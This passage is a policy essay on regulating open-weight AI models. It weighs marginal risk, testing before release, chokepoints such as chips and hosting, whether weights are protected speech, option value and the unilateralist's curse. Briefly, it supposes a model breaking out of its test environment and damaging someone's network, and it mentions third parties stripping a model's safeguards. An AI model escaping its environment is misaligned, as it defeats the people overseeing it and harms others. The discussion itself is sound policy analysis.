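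Several writers therefore want the United States to compete instead. Hedlin argues for making safer open models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who meet set conditions. A well-made American model could draw ordinary users away from less carefully made ones, but it would not stop a user from deliberately picking the model with the weakest safeguards.

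How much foreign releases undermine a national rule depends on the rule's purpose. A national rule can stop hospitals and banks from relying on software whose makers answer to Beijing, because those institutions obey the law. But it can keep a tool from criminals only until a foreign developer publishes an equivalent they can download. A four-month delay might be useful for repairing software flaws but nearly worthless for developing a vaccine.

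A handful of companies, most of them subject to one government, publish nearly all the leading open models, so the phrase "foreign developers" also overstates how dispersed the supply is. PGP's foreign competitors came from 35 countries, and small firms and volunteers could write them, but training a model like K3 takes an enormous number of advanced chips. If Beijing began refusing licences, the claim that somebody abroad will publish anyway would become much weaker within a few months.

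The remaining publishers would include American and European companies that their own governments could regulate. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they would endanger it too. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne. This falls far short of an agreement about weights, and each country has a commercial reason to wait for the other to act first.

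### Marginal risk and the case for caution

If copies and competitors are part of the background, the natural question about a new release is how much it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this the standard in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
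2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt to it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Open models may add little to the risk from fraudulent e-mails, because a person or a closed model can also write a convincing one, and the main defences, spam filters and browser warnings, don't depend on who wrote the text. Kapoor and colleagues found much better evidence that open models had worsened the problem of fake sexual images of real people. For most of the misuse they examined, including biological weapons, they concluded that existing studies had not shown how much risk open models added.

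Seger, Dreksler and colleagues had argued for caution a year earlier, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had mostly been good for software and AI research, but warned that for some future models capable of extreme harm, the risks of open release could outweigh the benefits. They doubted the usual comparison with open-source software, where many people look for flaws and everyone installs the fixes. No model update can remove society's vulnerability to a new pathogen, and some users will decline any update that makes a model less useful to them.

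They also argued that developers can get many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers supervised access, publishing smaller versions first or paying outsiders to look for problems. Özcan and colleagues develop a similar middle course, with tiers of release for different levels of risk.

Supporters of openness reply that supervised access lets the company decide who may study its product and gives users nothing of their own. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares the choice to one between free yeomen and corporate serfs, on the grounds that users can own an AI only if its weights are open. Safety testing does not address that objection, and people who care a great deal about ownership will accept more risk to have it.

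Advocates of caution reply that evidence of harm usually arrives after a release, when the developer can no longer act on it, so requiring proof before any restriction allows most releases to go ahead. They add that small increases in risk can accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise the annual chance of a serious attack by 0.3 percentage points, the chance ends up 3 points higher than it was at the start, even though each release looks trivial compared with the one before it.

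Both replies are right as far as they go, but testing a model before release takes some of the force out of the dispute, because it can produce evidence while the choice is still open. OpenAI did this when it fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker would. A delay for testing is worth its cost when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the model is seriously dangerous, *q* the chance that the test reveals it, *H* the harm that release would add, and *D* the cost of waiting. If *p* is 2%, *q* is 50% and the delay costs $50 million, the added harm has to exceed $5 billion. Marginal risk enters through *H*. If a competitor will publish an equally capable model four months later, *H* includes only the extra harm done in those four months.

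Nobody knows *p* precisely, so the formula can't settle the argument, which is mostly about *p* and *H* for models that don't exist yet. In cybersecurity, *H* may even be negative if defenders gain more than attackers, as the signatories of the July letter expect. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where an attacker might need only common materials while a defence would take years to manufacture and distribute.

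### What law can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Six chokepoints are available, but none can be fully controlled.

| Point of control | What law can do there | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Stop a dangerous model while one company holds it | Foreign developers, and abilities that testers fail to find |
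| Chips and training | Slow the development of the most capable models | Efficient training, distillation and smuggled chips |
| Hosting sites | Remove the easiest download | BitTorrent, private copies and foreign sites |
| Cloud providers | Identify or refuse customers who run large models | Small models and privately owned machines |
| Commercial users | Keep a model out of law-abiding firms | Criminals |
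| Liability | Make careless developers pay | Developers who are anonymous, abroad or bankrupt |

The first two act before anything becomes irreversible, which is a reason to prefer them for the worst dangers. But testing requires somebody to decide how much capability is too much. The Wire China warns that without reliable measurements some of those judgements may be wrong, and that an open model approved under a badly set threshold spreads everywhere. A regulator that wrongly approves a hosted model can reverse the decision later.

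Officials can count training compute, but it is a poor guide to capability. DeepSeek's R1 fell under the EU's threshold despite its capability. The Chinese draft tries to address this by adding size and a ranking, but a ranking only compares a model with its competitors, so the eleventh-best model could still be dangerous. Chip controls don't depend on where regulators set a threshold for models, and they can impede developers outside a country's jurisdiction. However, they also impede harmless research, and Amodei complains of widespread smuggling.

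Hosting sites and cloud companies are the usual points of control. If Hugging Face removed Kimi K3, users could still download it from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very large models. This would help detect new models being trained, but it would not catch someone who briefly rents machines to run an existing one.

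A ban on commercial use would be the easiest to enforce. Several governments have forbidden DeepSeek's app on official devices since early 2025, largely because it sends data to China. That reason doesn't apply when DeepSeek's weights run on an American server, because the data can stay there. A company might still worry about hidden flaws in the model, but a rule requiring careful inspection would address that better than one based on the model's country of origin.

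Developers can be held liable after releasing a model, which gives them a reason to consider safety beforehand without requiring them to ask permission. Liability works badly for disasters. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets is considering a release that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $500,000 because it can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, if an insurer would cover the risk.

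Blame is also hard to assign when a third party has removed a model's safeguards. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would cover a model that breaks out of its test environment and damages someone's network, but it seems not to cover one that does what a criminal asks.

These controls complement one another. Gatekeepers and commercial rules could contain most ordinary use, as they did for music and cryptocurrency, but they would do almost nothing to stop a single determined attacker. Only testing and chip controls offer much protection against that threat. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observes that governments from Brussels to Beijing are promoting open models while doing little to address the risks.

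### Are weights protected speech?

An American law requiring permission to publish weights would face a First Amendment challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme.

The argument that the First Amendment protects model weights starts from Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code. In 2000 a second appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are information, researchers publish them for others to study, and the Supreme Court has treated creating and sharing information as speech.

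That reasoning applies less well to weights. A programmer can read Bernstein's source code and learn how the cipher works, but nobody can read the model's 2.8 trillion weights, which training produced automatically. They are more like compiled code than source code. The judges who ruled for Bernstein, in an opinion their court later withdrew, stressed that they were not holding that all software is expressive.

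A model's answers might be more likely than its weights to count as speech, because they are in words. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. No appeals court has ruled on whether weights are speech.

A law restricting open-weight models could survive even if courts treat model weights as speech. The court that upheld the DeCSS ban accepted that code is speech. Under its approach, the government must show that a law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than needed. A rule based on a model's measured ability to attack computer networks would have a fair chance of passing that test, while a rule based on the political views in its output would almost certainly fail.

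Chinese companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to receive or republish their models do. The Supreme Court struck down a restriction on receiving foreign political mail in 1965. In January 2025, however, it accepted Congress's concerns about data collection and upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. A ban on using Chinese weights would fall somewhere between these two cases, and the government could not rely as heavily on concerns about data collection when the model runs on the user's own machine.

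A law's form would matter as much as its subject. Courts are most suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak, so liability after publication would be easier to defend than a licence, even though it comes too late to prevent an irreversible release. If a licence is necessary, the obvious model is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case in which the Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal and carry the burden of proof. A testing law with a fixed deadline and prompt judicial review could meet those conditions, but a secret letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be much less likely to.

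## Whether it is legitimate to take a choice away from later governments

Courts can decide whether a government may block the publication of a model's weights, but whether a developer should publish them to prevent later regulation is a moral question. The same question applies to every technology in this history. Zimmermann released PGP, and Wilson released his pistol design, partly so that no later legislature could reverse the decision, and most of the people who would live with the results had no say.

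### The case for tying a government's hands

Defenders of the strategy argue that a law protecting private communication lasts only until a legislature repeals it, and that people under the worst governments never get such a law, whereas a program on millions of computers protects people in both situations. Defenders also point out that bills of rights take choices away from later governments, and that most people consider this their main virtue, so they conclude that limiting later governments can't be wrong in itself.

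A second argument concerns power. *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, large, expensive machines that few people controlled until hobbyists helped start the personal computer revolution. It raises the concern that restrictions on closed models and America's lag in open ones make a similar spread of power less likely this time. Lambert and Xu add in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that open development lets the public see how a technology works.

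The third argument is that rules favour groups that already exist. Legislators in 2008 could hear from taxi owners but not from ride-hailing passengers, because ride-hailing had no passengers yet. A developer who asks permission first, as Facebook did with Libra, has no users to speak up for the product. This is a good reason to release early but a weaker one for making a release irreversible, because Uber gained users who could speak up for its service even though it could switch that service off.

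### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has developed the argument about power in more detail than most. In his first long essay on the subject, "My techno-optimism", he responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and, according to Fortune (2023), agreed with much of it. In *d/acc* (2025), he explains what he would add, which he calls "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, provided they don't give more power to a central authority. His examples include open-source vaccines, air filtering and secure software.

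Buterin argues that when attack is easy, frightened people accept a protector who may then rule them permanently, and that easy defence lets them stay safe without one. He distrusts safety plans that rely on central control because "the center is often itself the source of risk". For instance, safety laws usually exempt the armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

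This does not justify releasing everything. Buterin criticises people who want to decentralise technology without asking whether it helps attackers, since the result could be a catastrophe or a strongman taking power. PGP does well by his standard, although it also protects criminals' messages, while a printable carbine does badly. AI models are harder to classify, because the same model can find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it.

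He also supports some legal control. He would make users liable for harm they cause with AI, and probably also the companies that develop or host it. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover all the chips or none, so no army could get an exemption.

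Such a pause would affect models already published. People would still have the weights of Kimi K3, but few could find 32 working GPUs to run them on. Buterin admits that the effect would be temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

Buterin's view of slowing AI seems to have hardened since then. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reported in November that he considered attempts to slow it hopeless. In an exchange with the writer Scott Alexander, he has also attacked "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories get ahead of less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, he argues that this would concentrate decisions about AI and make even the safety-minded laboratories distrust one another. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls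 for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* lists his alternatives, including open access to models, distributed defences and international oversight.

Open access and oversight conflict if access means published weights. They conflict less if developers publish weaker models and overseers concentrate on the strongest ones, but then somebody has to decide which models belong in each group.

### Deciding for people who were never asked

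If a minister makes a bad decision about technology, voters can remove the minister and the next one can reverse the decision. Voters have no such power over a developer, and later governments may be unable to undo an irreversible release. A release also constrains good governments as well as bad ones. Zimmermann could not write a program that kept out a dictator's police but let in investigators with a proper warrant in a kidnapping case.

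The comparison with a bill of rights is weaker when it comes to how the constraint is adopted and reversed. The US First Amendment needed the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and Americans could repeal it the same way. A developer can publish a file without consulting anyone, and there is no procedure for changing that decision later.

Decentralised technology can begin with a very centralised choice. A chief executive who publishes a powerful model makes a decision for the whole world, even if it leaves him with less power. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) accepts the principle in its title but calls Zuckerberg the last person anyone should trust to deliver it.

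A rule that developers must get everyone's consent would forbid nearly all invention, including the printing press. It seems more reasonable to ask how much risk a release poses to people who didn't choose it, and whether they can protect themselves later. PGP posed some risk to them, because police lost evidence that might have helped victims of crime. A printable gun poses more, and a model that could help someone start a pandemic would endanger everybody.

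### What waiting is worth

Economists can put a price on the problem Collingridge described, of acting before anyone knows the effects. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices that nobody can undo. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a virgin redwood forest. Loggers can still clear the forest later if they leave it alone now, but nobody can restore it once it is cleared. If people will soon know more about what the forest is worth, keeping the choice open has a value, called option value. The French economist Claude Henry also published a similar analysis in 1974.

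Suppose a new technology will yield a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is harmless. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case it will still yield 10 in the first period but cause a loss of 60 in the second. Before the second period begins, everyone learns whether it is harmful.

| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, irreversibly | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 6 |
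| Wait, then release only if harmless | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Release now, and withdraw if harmful | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 | 18 |

An irreversible release is worth 10 + 8 − 12 = 6, so it looks good if compared only with never releasing. Waiting is worth 2 more, even though it gives up all of the first period's benefit. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the term in its title for this difference between the value of waiting and that of the better immediate commitment, whether to release or never to release.

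Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows why information can't make the later choice worse on average. If *A* and *B* are the uncertain values of releasing and not releasing in the second period, then

average of the larger of *A* and *B* ≥ the larger of their averages.

Someone who knows the facts can choose the better action in each case, instead of the one that is better on average. In the example, the informed choice is worth 8. Without information, releasing in the second period would be worth 8 − 12 = −4, so the best choice would be to do nothing, which is worth 0. This reasoning doesn't assume risk aversion, because the calculation uses only averages, but it does assume that people learn something by waiting. If they learn nothing, the irreversible release is the better choice, because it is worth 6 and waiting is worth 0.

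The release that somebody can withdraw is far better than the other two, which is the economic case for offering a model through a hosted service before publishing its weights.

A developer may object that a competitor will release the technology anyway. If a competitor does so in the first period, society gets 6 whatever the developer does. If the probability of this is *r*, the advantage of waiting shrinks from 2 to 2(1 − *r*), which is only 0.2 at *r* = 0.9. The advantage never becomes negative, although a company might still lose customers by waiting. Developers also influence one another's estimates of *r*. If each releases the technology because it expects the others to, their predictions can all be correct even though none of them wanted the result.

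A company's calculation can differ greatly from society's. If the developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm, an immediate release is worth 10 + 8 − 1.2 = 16.8 to it, and waiting is still worth 8. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) similarly finds, using a model of a whole economy, that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually and that private firms may adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

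Their model assumes that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that the harms show up only through use. Rapid adoption can then be best even for a fairly pessimistic regulator, especially if it is reversible, but a limited start may be better if adoption is irreversible. Each assumption fits some dangers. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability in a laboratory, but they would struggle to measure how years of talking to chatbots affect teenagers there.

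In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a technology can grow but never shrink, and the firm may know more about the danger than the regulator. They prove that a cap on how fast the technology grows, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows. They think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. They leave the question of who should set such limits to democratic deliberation.

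A limit on how fast companies expand access could work for a hosted model, which a company can offer to a thousand customers and then to a million, but not for published weights.

### Ten careful developers

Suppose ten developers could each publish the same dangerous model. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication would be good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

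Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each actor's estimate is the true value of an action plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The group makes too many mistakes even if nobody in it is selfish or biased, because its most optimistic member decides for everyone.

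One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Real developers' mistakes aren't independent. If all ten relied on one safety test, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the 40% would fall towards 5%. But they also share commercial pressures, which could push each developer's chance of error well above 5%.

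Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Talking.** The actors share their evidence and try to agree. This can fail if they still disagree afterwards, or if the evidence is itself dangerous to share.
- **Discounting.** Each actor asks what it would mean if everyone else had decided against the action, and demands a better estimate before going ahead. In one of their examples, the best threshold rises from 0 for a lone actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four.
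- **Deferring.** Actors keep their own opinions but follow the law, a majority vote, or their honest guess about how a vote would go.

If the ten developers voted and publication needed at least six votes, the chance of a wrong release would in theory fall from 40% to about three in a million, again assuming independent mistakes. In a similar case, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and they kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar, California, set guidelines the following February.

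Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a poll of those able to act leaves out everyone who never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among companies with powerful models would omit any company that had refused to build one, along with the billions of people a bad release might hurt. Deferring to national law doesn't solve this, because the most permissive country would then decide for the rest.

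Shared restraint can also block good releases. If ten developers all had to agree, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good release, the chance of a veto would be 40%. A majority vote avoids this when mistakes are independent, but not when everyone makes the same one. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that such defiance usually helps.

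Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, a problem that also affects the history of PGP. They add that the public might have supported Ellsberg if it had been included in the vote. Even if unilateral action has done more good than harm so far, they say, that could be because people used to defer too much to authority, which may not be true of scientists today.

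The unilateralist's curse applies better to some releases than to others, because the argument assumes that everyone agrees on what would be good and disagrees only about the facts. Zimmermann and the FBI wanted different things, so the argument doesn't show that he made a mistake. Decisions about pandemic risk come much closer to meeting the argument's assumption, because nearly everyone wants to prevent an engineered pandemic, and developers disagree mainly about whether a particular model would make one more likely.

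### Restrictions can become permanent too

The case for "wait and learn" depends on the wait ending. New York City's one-year pause on new ride-hailing licences is now in its ninth year, and controls on encryption exports lasted for decades. Sunstein warns that policymakers often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", because a precaution may itself have permanent effects.

Restrictions can last for several reasons. In Gans's model, a sufficiently pessimistic regulator allows no adoption, so no evidence emerges that could change its mind. People who profit from a restriction also defend it. Licensed drivers, for example, may defend a limit on new licences. The most serious case is a restriction that weakens the people who would repeal it. If a restriction lets a government read everyone's messages, the government can find its opponents before they organise.

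The earlier example can include this danger. Let *s* be the chance that a government keeps blocking the technology after learning that it is harmless. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − *s*), which falls below 6 once *s* is more than a quarter. Adding the chance *r* that somebody else releases first, the advantage of waiting over an irreversible release becomes

(1 − *r*) × (2 − 8*s*).

A high *r* makes the decision matter less, but only *s* can change which choice is better. Two people can therefore agree on the facts about a technology and reach opposite conclusions because only one of them trusts their government to lift a temporary ban.

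Distrust of government doesn't necessarily favour an irreversible release over one that somebody can withdraw. If the government would wrongly shut down a harmless service with probability *s*, the third option is worth 18 − 8*s*. Even if wrongful withdrawal is certain (*s* = 1), that is 10, which is still the highest value in this example. The result would change if losing the technology did more harm than the loss of its ordinary benefits, as it might for dissidents who depended on encryption to stay out of prison.

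Sunstein (2003) argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because action and inaction both carry risks and the principle forbids both. The Center for Progressive Reform answers that the risks of acting and not acting are often unequal. Its example is offshore oil drilling, where saving energy could replace some wells without creating a comparable danger.

The risks of release and restriction are symmetrical only if the restriction is about as hard to repeal as the release is to recall, and a mistake in either direction does similar damage. The first condition usually fails, because a legislature can repeal a law quickly but nobody can recall a released file. However, a mistaken restriction can do more damage than a mistaken release. With encryption, each criminal who hides a message does limited harm, while a state that reads every message might make itself impossible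 to remove. This is a respectable argument for releasing PGP, even though Zimmermann did so without asking anyone's permission.

For AI models, the answer depends on what the model can do and how the restriction works. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, releasing it by mistake might kill people. Delaying it by mistake would mostly postpone benefits, though some of those would be medical, so people could die from the delay too. The risks of release and restriction are most alike in the case Buterin fears, where a restriction leaves one company or government permanently in control of the most powerful systems. People can agree that a pandemic and a permanent dictatorship are both irreversible and still disagree about which is more likely.

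Legislators can lower *s* by giving a restriction an expiry date, requiring tests while it is in force and letting independent researchers see the results. These measures also weaken the excuse for evading the restriction. A company that publishes weights to escape a 90-day safety test can't claim Zimmermann's justification, because he feared a ban with no end.
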